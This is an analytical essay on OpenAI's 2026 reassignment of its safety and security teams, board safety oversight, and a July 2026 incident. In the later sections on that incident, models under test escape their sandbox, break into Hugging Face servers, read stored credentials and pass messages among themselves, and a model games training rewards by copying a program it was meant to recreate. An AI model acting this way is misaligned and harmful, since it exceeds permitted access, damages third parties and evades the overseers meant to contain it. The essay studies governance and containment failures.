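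Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and often criticises OpenAI over safety, seems to have paid the change little attention. The contents list of *AI #162*, from early April, has more than thirty entries, including one on OpenAI's $122 billion funding round but none on the handover. Several days later, in *OpenAI #16*, he listed ways OpenAI had retreated from safety. He named the closures of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and the disappearance of safety from the "most significant activities" on the company's tax disclosure form, but not the memo, which was then about two weeks old.

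This silence is only weak evidence that safety researchers approved. Anthropic had just leaked the existence of its Mythos model, and a judge had ruled in its dispute with the US Department of War, so people who follow AI safety had plenty of other news to discuss. The Information's article was also behind a paywall, and many readers probably learned of the handover only from half a sentence in a story about a video app.

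### The power to block a launch

Independence matters because a boss controls a subordinate's pay, staff and promotion, and also decides whether to take the subordinate's advice. A head of safety who expects to lose an argument with Chen may therefore never start it. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because there would be no record of the objection.

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A lending department gets credit for a loan immediately, while the losses may arrive years later. The US Federal Reserve's Regulation YY therefore requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee of the board. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of risk.

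OpenAI met part of that standard before the memo, when the head of safety probably reported to Altman. Afterwards, it resembled a bank whose risk officer reports to the head of lending.

The comparison isn't perfect, because safety staff help to repair the models they test, while a risk officer doesn't usually redesign the loans. The case for integration rests on that repair work. Banks also have decades of data on defaults, so a risk officer can often quantify an objection, while a safety tester may have only a handful of alarming conversations. This makes independence more important at an AI company, because a boss with a stake in the outcome can more easily dismiss disputable evidence.

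OpenAI's finance department is an example from inside the company. On 6 April, Fortune (2026) asked whether it was strange for a chief financial officer to report to anyone but the chief executive. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had reported to Fidji Simo since August 2025. According to an earlier report in The Information, Altman had excluded Friar from key financial meetings, and people noticed her absence from one because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same topic.

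A finance chief, like a head of safety, sometimes has to tell the chief executive that a plan is too risky. The reporting line may not have caused the finance chief's absence, but the episode shows that a senior person at OpenAI could hold the right title and still be missing when decisions were made. A head of safety two levels below Altman would have even less claim to take part in them.

The independence argument is therefore a convincing reason to think the head of safety lost power. How much the change weakened safety in practice depends on what Altman would have done about the objections that no longer reached him.

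### What Altman kept for himself

Before the memo, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that he had hired and promoted good people, adding, "I delegate a lot to them." He said he also tried to make sure he understood "what the core thing for us to do is", and in the same answer he mentioned the infrastructure OpenAI needed to build. If Altman delegates most things and stays close to the core work, then by March 2026 that work was money and datacenters.

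Altman's May 2025 message strengthens this argument. In it, he said that Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report to him. Of those three groups, the memo placed only Safety Systems under another executive, as far as the reports show.

But a chief executive also keeps the jobs that nobody else can do, such as negotiating with the largest investors. Chen can supervise a safety team, and he understands the models better than Altman does. So Altman could have delegated safety even if he thought it was as important as fundraising.

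Altman's focus also changes often. When OpenAI announced Chen's promotion in March 2025, Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* described Altman as "shifting his focus solely to the technical side". A year later he was moving towards finance and construction. His choice in 2026 may show what he found most urgent that spring rather than what he thought most important.

Friar's position is another reason for caution about inferring Altman's priorities from reporting lines. Altman kept the task of raising capital, yet Friar, the company's finance chief, didn't report to him. The priorities argument needs evidence of what Altman thought about safety work itself, and a magazine profile provided some less than two weeks after the memo.

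### The New Yorker profile

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" in The New Yorker on 6 April 2026. They conducted more than 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. They also had memos by Ilya Sutskever and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead at OpenAI who now runs its rival Anthropic.

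"My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff," Altman told Farrow and Marantz. People in that tradition worry above all that humans could lose control of very capable AI systems, which might then kill everyone. Altman insisted that he still prioritized these matters. When the reporters pressed him for specifics, he said, "We still will run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." When they asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on "existential safety", a company representative replied, "That’s not, like, a thing."

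The "vibes" remark is the best evidence for the priorities argument because Altman was describing his own outlook. But it doesn't establish why he gave up the safety teams, and he doesn't connect it to the memo in the passages that Tech Brew and TheZvi quote. Someone can also feel out of step with the traditional safety movement and still want careful tests of whether AI models help people make bioweapons. Much of Safety Systems' work is testing of that kind.

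The profile's allegations about safety procedures are older and more specific. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and Tasha McCauley, a board member, learned of the breach from an employee as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the review "just was kind of completely ignored".

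Another allegation concerns a chip venture for which Altman hoped to raise trillions of dollars. Many employees learned of the plan from the Wall Street Journal in February 2024. Altman then insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, a head of Superalignment, sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

According to Amodei, OpenAI put fundraising ahead of a safety commitment in 2019. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another developer, and to help it, if that developer came close to building AGI safely first. Amodei put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands during negotiations over Microsoft's investment, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal closed, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a developer. He said Altman denied the provision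 existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it.

Altman says he doesn't remember that exchange. The Decoder quotes his general defence that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes his mind, but he works in a field where "things change extremely quickly". Asked whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, he first answered that many businesses could have a huge impact. He later said in a statement that it did, and that he felt "the weight of the responsibility every day".

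These accounts warrant caution. Amodei competes with Altman, and Sutskever voted to fire him. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the two men's documents describe an accumulation of alleged deceptions but contain no "smoking gun". Mowshowitz, who believes Altman lies often, found their article mostly fair but thought its framing sometimes made events look more suspicious than they were.

After the profile appeared, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the company's alignment team, to which he belongs, as "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs at OpenAI". When someone asked whether the team worked on existential safety under another name, he replied that it did so as much as Superalignment had, for example by looking for deceptive behaviour in models and supervising their written reasoning. Mowshowitz answered that such work was worthwhile but mostly helped with present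 and near-future models, and that OpenAI had no serious plan for aligning superintelligent ones.

Roon was replying to the profile rather than to the handover. His posts show that at least one person doing the work thought it had plenty of support, but alignment researchers were already part of the wider research organisation, and their experience may not match that of the Safety Systems staff whom Altman had just moved there.

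Altman responded to the profile on Friday 10 April, hours after someone firebombed his home. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that he didn't want power over AI to become too concentrated. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that he had stopped taking the risks seriously, though Platformer also noted his skill at reassuring people that he is on their side.

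By mid-April, the public argument about safety at OpenAI was mostly about whether Altman was honest. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast released on 14 April, covered three themes in discussing the profile: safety and alignment, possible fraud, and national security.

### Whether Altman's oversight had protected safety

The profile makes the handover harder to criticize, because the worse Altman's record on safety, the less safety staff lost when he stopped supervising them. Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that the profile supported his long-standing view that Altman should not be trusted. Anyone who agrees with him has little reason to want the head of safety to report to Altman.

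Altman's critics made a similar point in 2024, when they wanted him further from safety oversight. After Superalignment closed, OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. Fortune (2024) predicted that people would question his role, given Leike's accusations. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* reported that US senators and former employees objected, and that some of the former employees suggested his presence undermined the committee. Altman left the committee in September 2024.

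The history of OpenAI's safety teams suggests that Altman protected them poorly. OpenAI closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment while he was chief executive. Four people who worked on Superalignment or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, rather than the promised 20%. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

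Publishing research on the risks of AGI became harder in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that researchers who tried faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

This record shows that Altman's general authority over the company did little for safety, but it shows less clearly that his direct oversight failed. Leike complained about the missing computing power to Mira Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The vice president of research had also been refusing the team's requests. So the best-documented failure involved a safety team that depended on research and technology executives for its resources. The March memo put Safety Systems in a similar position.

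Safety Systems itself stayed open while it reported to Altman, possibly because a company needs someone to test its products before release, whoever is in charge. There is no well-documented case from the ten months before the memo of Altman either overruling the head of safety or siding with him against another executive. Reorganisations continued after Altman stepped back. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later split up the Preparedness team as well, although the company disputes that description.

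Roon offered a more innocent explanation, that the closures usually had "more to do with people than functions". On this view, a team may close because its leader leaves, while other staff continue the work. This is plausible for some closures, since AGI Readiness ended when Miles Brundage left, but it doesn't explain why Superalignment was short of chips before its leaders left.

The people who objected to Altman in 2024 wanted oversight from someone with less to gain from a launch, but Chen had at least as much reason as Altman to want OpenAI's models finished on time. Altman was probably a weak protector of safety, so the handover weakened it less than it would have under a chief executive with a better record.

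## Whether the board's safety committee makes the reporting line unimportant

Supporters and critics of the handover both assume that it matters who supervises the safety team. A third view is that it matters very little, because the power to stop a dangerous release lies outside the reporting line, with a board committee and company-wide rules. If that is right, Chen could not release a model that the committee wants to hold back, even if he were impatient to do so.

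Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Fortune in May 2026 that safety cannot be one man's job. His objection applies to OpenAI's old arrangement as much as to the new one. When the head of safety depended on Altman, the protection lasted only as long as Altman kept his attention on safety, and depending on Chen has the same weakness. An outside check would help if the people running it can stop a launch and know when they need to.

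### The Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its first members were Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of Quora) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony). They had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024), so Altman was helping to advise the board about the company he ran.

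Two more directors joined the committee that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was still a member when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment.

Altman left the safety committee in September 2024 and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. According to OpenAI, the committee could now delay a release until the company dealt with its safety concerns, not just make recommendations, and management would brief it on the safety tests for major models. It was to oversee launches "along with the full board", where Altman kept his seat. OpenAI called the committee independent, meaning that no executive belonged to it, but its members were still directors of OpenAI.

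The committee's legal position became much stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object, but only after OpenAI made commitments about its governance.

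The most important undertaking for this question gives the committee the power to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The committee can use this power even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It also remains a committee of the nonprofit, so the company's board cannot abolish it.

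The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court.

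The safety teams never had this kind of protection. OpenAI could close Superalignment or AGI Readiness whenever it chose, without having to tell anyone outside the company first. But California is entitled only to advance notice, and an attorney general who disliked a change would still have to find grounds to fight it.

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he can attend all of the company's board meetings. For most of the following year, every other director served on both boards. OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year. In a September review by lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that the company had yet to name one.

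OpenAI appears to have met that promise in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board and would recuse himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. He is unlikely to be complacent. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

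OpenAI does not seem to have published a full list of the committee's current members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman probably still serve alongside Kolter and Christiano.

### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for a risky launch. It applies to three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

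Suppose the model in the invented hospital example can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended computers, which would make it High in cybersecurity. The testers run automated evaluations and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Because the model is High, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Staff describe these in a Safeguards Report, with evidence of how well they work. That report would cover the filter that stops only seven attempts in ten.

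Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that took over safety governance in 2025. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Here it might well recommend the three-week delay the tester wanted.

The group only gives advice, however, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes the final decision on how much remaining risk to accept and whether to launch. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting the group.

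The Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision and demand more information, and the board can reverse it. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not include the committee's own power to halt a release. Jordan News describes the committee as having "final authority" over releases, which is partly right. The committee can block a launch, but Altman or his designee decides whether to propose one.

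The memo therefore did not by itself take the launch decision away from Altman. He stopped supervising the people who write the reports but kept, at least on paper, the power to act on them. The rule also remained in place after the memo. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI still referred readers to this procedure for details of how it approves launches, and no later version of the procedure appears to be public.

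Altman may have designated someone else, but OpenAI has not said. If he chose Chen, the executive responsible for improving the models would also decide how much risk to accept from them. That would be a bigger change than the one in the memo, and Altman could make it without amending the framework.

The procedure also doesn't cover every launch, because it deals with risks of "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of the problems Safety Systems deals with are much smaller, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress, and the framework does not require a report to the Safety Advisory Group about those. The committee could still intervene, but an objection would normally go up the reporting line, which has led to Chen since March.

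### Legal duties and the company's own rules

OpenAI has some duties no matter who runs its safety teams. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reports on its most advanced models, and to tell the authorities about critical safety incidents. OpenAI's governance framework is also meant to satisfy the European Union's code of practice.

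According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates the framework it published to comply with the law. That gives Chen and Altman the same reason to follow it. But the law mostly requires a company to describe its procedures and follow them, and lets the company choose who runs them. A head of safety who loses an argument with Chen can't use SB 53 to demand a meeting with Altman.

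The campaign also calls the framework that OpenAI wrote for SB 53 a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework. The SB 53 framework leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and makes consulting outside experts optional. The criticism is mostly fair, although the newer document is stricter in one respect. It covers disasters that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the older framework's.

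OpenAI had to apply the older promise in August 2026. The Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might already have reached that level. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

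OpenAI paused some training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it slowed down and specified the safeguards, as the rule required. Not For Private Gain answers that OpenAI improvised the safeguards when it needed them, instead of applying a standard it had already set.

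Both descriptions can be true. The rule made OpenAI slow down, which is evidence for the third view. But OpenAI's executives then decided what counted as good enough, while a valuable model was on hold until they decided. A rule like this depends heavily on who applies it, so the choice of executive still matters.

### Whether the committee has used its power

For a long time there was no public evidence that the committee had ever delayed anything. When the restructuring went through, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Days later, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company took certain safety measures. He declined, because its proceedings were confidential, to say whether it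 had ever had to halt or change a release.

Kolter said more under oath on 12 May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also asked many other times for more data before its final review, which had held up the model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

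This is the best evidence for the third view, and it considerably weakens Weissman's criticism. The requests for more data are particularly encouraging because they suggest that the members read what they receive and notice gaps. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management could easily accept. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't include the models or dates, so it doesn't show whether the committee became more or less active after the March change.

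Neither Kolter nor the committee appears to have commented publicly on that change. OpenAI may not have needed their permission. It promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and moving a team from one executive to another probably doesn't qualify. The committee's approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", which could include a decision about who supervises the safety team. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words.

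### What the committee can find out

The committee can halt any launch, but it first has to learn that something is wrong. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company gives its directors, so he has no automatic right to hear about a problem that management doesn't report to them. The committee can also demand reports if it knows what to ask for.

In the hospital example, Chen might honestly consider the tester's one long conversation unrepresentative and approve a Safeguards Report that describes the filter as adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, Altman and the committee would then all judge the launch using a report that leaves out the best reason to delay it.

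Any employee can bypass their manager and report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Reporting helps most when someone has clearly broken a rule. A tester who merely disagrees with Chen about a filter would be accusing a senior executive of a breach over what may only be poor judgement.

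The committee also has little capacity to investigate for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

Under the California memorandum, the company must lend the nonprofit employees and technology that it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the last word if the two disagree. The nonprofit could borrow safety researchers, who would know the models well but might have to assess the work of a manager they would later return to. The committee would have a more independent source of information if the nonprofit hired its own staff.

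The staff shortage matters most for problems that build up before anyone is ready to launch a model. Some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after earlier failures to contain its models. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about those failures before the break-in, though OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The company's own researchers are much better placed to notice such problems. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns they had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Five part-time directors would probably not have discovered this without the researchers, who work under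 Chen.

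## What the Hugging Face break-in showed about security under Greg Brockman

OpenAI's security team had been in Greg Brockman's organisation for about three months when the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in was the most severe test of Altman's decision to put security there, although it also involved work that belonged to Mark Chen's side of the company.

### What the models did and who noticed

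OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Its staff had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. The models left the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke in to look for them.

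An internal research prototype did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part in the break-in. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of code. The models also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the software that watches OpenAI's network for intruders.

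Hugging Face suffered most, having to replace credentials, rebuild machines and bring in forensic specialists. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but said the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company was still checking whether customers or partners had lost data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

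Hugging Face was also the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring software flagged. The company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own network led its security staff to the ExploitGym tests, and a day later they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved.

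In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but the company took at least a week to learn that the models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Altman had given up direct oversight of security, but he still announced the "significant security incident" himself on social media, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, pointed out that no law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, because the state laws on AI incidents apply only to much greater harm. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so the company's part in the attack would probably have come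 out anyway.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the models reached Hugging Face. The dates below come from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | A model wrote a file of its own to a shared internal service, the first known case | OpenAI has described no response |
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using an improvised message board, and other models reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp that models were exchanging messages, or why it mattered |
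| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that models had gained administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Models regained access to the internet | OpenAI's security staff began to investigate on 19 July, after a new alert |

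The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The staff on call already knew that models in the test were using the shared service to move around OpenAI's network, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to a faster response, but wrote "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

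OpenAI also had software that might have caught the models. It reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was running by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the software after studying this incident. Even so, it was strange to leave the software off while asking models to hack things with their safeguards disabled.

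An OpenAI employee had already described this gap to Booth in July, on condition of anonymity. The employee said the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI's August account supports this.

The same employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside OpenAI and that nobody could patch every hole a creative model might find. The first claim has some support. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model after it escaped its sandbox. But the employee did not say when such incidents began, so they could have started before or after March.

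It is harder to establish how alarmed OpenAI's staff were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, mentions news reports that the company's safety teams were alarmed. This evidence is second-hand, but it counts against a theory circulating at the time that OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models.

There is only weak evidence that staff let the tests continue because of pressure to release products. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, two days after testing resumed, so people at OpenAI had good reason to hurry that week. But the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release, and no launch depended on its score.

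### Who was responsible for the test environment

OpenAI does not appear to have named the executive or team in charge of the environment where the tests ran. It calls the environment part of its research infrastructure and says it used the same system for training and evaluation. Brockman's scaling organisation was responsible for getting computing power to researchers, so its engineers probably ran at least some of the environment's machines. The security team, which also reported to him, handled the alerts.

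Chen's side of the company also had a large part in it. Measuring a model's cybersecurity abilities is safety work, and safety had moved to research in March. The people who planned the tests therefore probably worked under Chen, and they or their managers would have had a say in which safeguards to leave off.

The models' behaviour also came partly from their training, which was research work. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around tools that didn't work. In one case, a model had to recreate a program without seeing it. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward.

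ExploitGym then gave the models plenty of reason to try something similar. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The models rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. A better security team could have contained this behaviour but not removed it through training.

The incident therefore involved both safety and security, which Altman had given to different executives in March. OpenAI has not identified the team that noticed the odd behaviour in late May. If it was one of Chen's, its warning had to pass from his organisation to Brockman's, and the memo may have made that slightly less likely. But a chief executive rarely hears about strange files on a server, and engineers in different departments can message each other whoever their bosses are.

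OpenAI's remedies suggest the bigger problem was unclear authority at a much lower level. The company said it would write clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI could have adopted that rule under either Altman or Brockman.

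### Whether the weakness was there before March

The earliest case OpenAI has found of a model misusing the system dates from 20 April, almost four weeks after the memo. The system may have been weak long before then.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said this one was never truly sealed because the models could still reach a service that supplied software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most sensitive computers from the internet. OpenAI wrote that its controls had "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time, which amounts to saying that it had accepted some risk for convenience. It did not say when it made that decision.

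Brockman gave a better clue in early September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "sometime in Q1" OpenAI had begun to think seriously about the very capable hacking models that were coming. It had some of its best engineers design and build a new sandbox from scratch, as secure as they could make it on cloud computers. The first quarter ended a week after the memo, so OpenAI was probably already worried about its existing sandboxes while Altman still oversaw security.

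Brockman therefore most likely inherited the weakness along with the security team. But he had been running the scaling organisation for more than a year by then, and if his engineers had built the test environment, part of the weakness came from work he already oversaw.

### Brockman's explanation

Brockman first discussed the incident at a meeting with journalists in New York, days after OpenAI disclosed it. Forlini reports that he called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and suggested that models now had so many abilities that a company could lose track of one. He said OpenAI was taking the incident very seriously and examining its whole pipeline.

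Brockman was more direct in August, when he admitted on his personal blog that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* rightly singled out this sentence as the most important in a long post. The Next Web also asked who makes such estimates now and whether that person can stop a launch.

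The admission is welcome, but it explains only part of what went wrong. OpenAI might have built a weak sandbox because it underestimated its models, but by 27 June its staff had watched the models get around the controls and still let the test run. Safety staff under Chen would normally assess what the models can do, while responding to the alarm was the job of Brockman's own security team.

Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that OpenAI didn't seem to have been particularly concerned about cybersecurity, and asked why it had not used its models to look for holes in its own sandbox. OpenAI had been talking publicly since February about the hacking abilities it expected. Brockman replied that the work had been inside a sandbox, and that a search a few months earlier would have achieved much less because the models were weaker.

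His second answer is not convincing. OpenAI's models found serious flaws in the test environment in June without anyone asking them to look there. The models could have found at least some of those flaws for the security team.

Brockman had a stronger case when he described OpenAI's response. He said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work and had used Astra, its newest model, to find and fix flaws in its own systems. OpenAI also paused some training. An executive in charge of both security and computing can move engineers quickly, which is the advantage supporters of the March arrangement would expect. Altman could have given the same order, though it would have gone to Brockman's staff.

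Brockman also told Stratechery that the new approach had required "a cultural change in a lot of ways", with teams working together much more closely. Putting security under scaling in March was supposed to bring security staff and engineers together, but by Brockman's account, much of that change was recent.

### Brockman's growing list of jobs

Brockman had less time for security in July than he'd had in March. From April he was covering for Fidji Simo as head of product, so when the alarm sounded on 27 June he was responsible for computing, security and products. OpenAI was also about to release GPT-5.6, and Brockman told journalists that the company had to work "very closely" with the Trump administration on that launch.

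Brockman's job kept growing after the break-in. He kept Simo's job permanently after a chronic illness led her to step down, and in August he phoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. Brad Lightcap, a senior executive who had been there eight years, left at about the same time. The Next Web cites CNBC as saying that Brockman now oversaw OpenAI's most important and most profitable projects. "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," he told CNBC.

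By November, The Information was describing Brockman's push into cybersecurity and, in its headline, a "Showdown Over AI Safety". A bigger cybersecurity business would give him a commercial reason to care about OpenAI's own defences, because few customers would buy protection from a company that can't contain its models. It would also give him a reason to want models that are better at hacking. The head of security reports to Brockman, who has to weigh those two aims against each other while also running a product line and a sales force.

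### Whether another reporting line would have prevented the break-in

The new arrangement arguably failed. Altman had put security under Brockman, who also ran the company's computers, which should have made it easy to install better protection. OpenAI's engineers had been working on a much stronger sandbox since early in the year, but the company did not require a more secure type of sandbox for all work in this environment until 20 July, after the break-in. It then brought in strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Critics of the March change would say that Brockman's organisation had been unwilling to slow research earlier because its main job was to keep it moving.

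But much of the evidence suggests that the break-in could have happened under anyone. OpenAI responded seriously on 5 July. Staff shut down the service, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's developer about one of them. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early the next day the models were on the internet again. On-call staff, several levels below any executive, had made the decision to continue on 27 June. Altman had just said he needed to spend his time on money and datacenters, so he might not have overseen security more closely if its head had still reported to him that summer.

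Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, told Booth that people should prepare for a world in which even the best containment practices aren't good enough. This weakens the argument against Brockman but doesn't clear him, because the whole industry may have been careless. Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants also suggests that OpenAI fell some way short of the best practices available.

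The March change probably didn't cause the break-in. The weakness seems to be older, and the worst decisions on record were made too far down the company for the head of security's boss to have much effect on them. But the evidence casts doubt on the promise that security would work better beside the engineers. In the first three months of the new arrangement, OpenAI did not add monitoring to its most dangerous tests, and a warning from late May did not reach the people who needed it in July.

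The security team's requests from April to early July would help show whether the reporting line did harm. It did if staff asked for monitoring on these tests, or for the new sandbox, and Brockman's managers refused because it would slow research. If nobody asked, the reporting line hardly mattered. It would also help to know how on-call staff treated similar alarms before March, and which team saw the first signs in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so some of these records may eventually become public.

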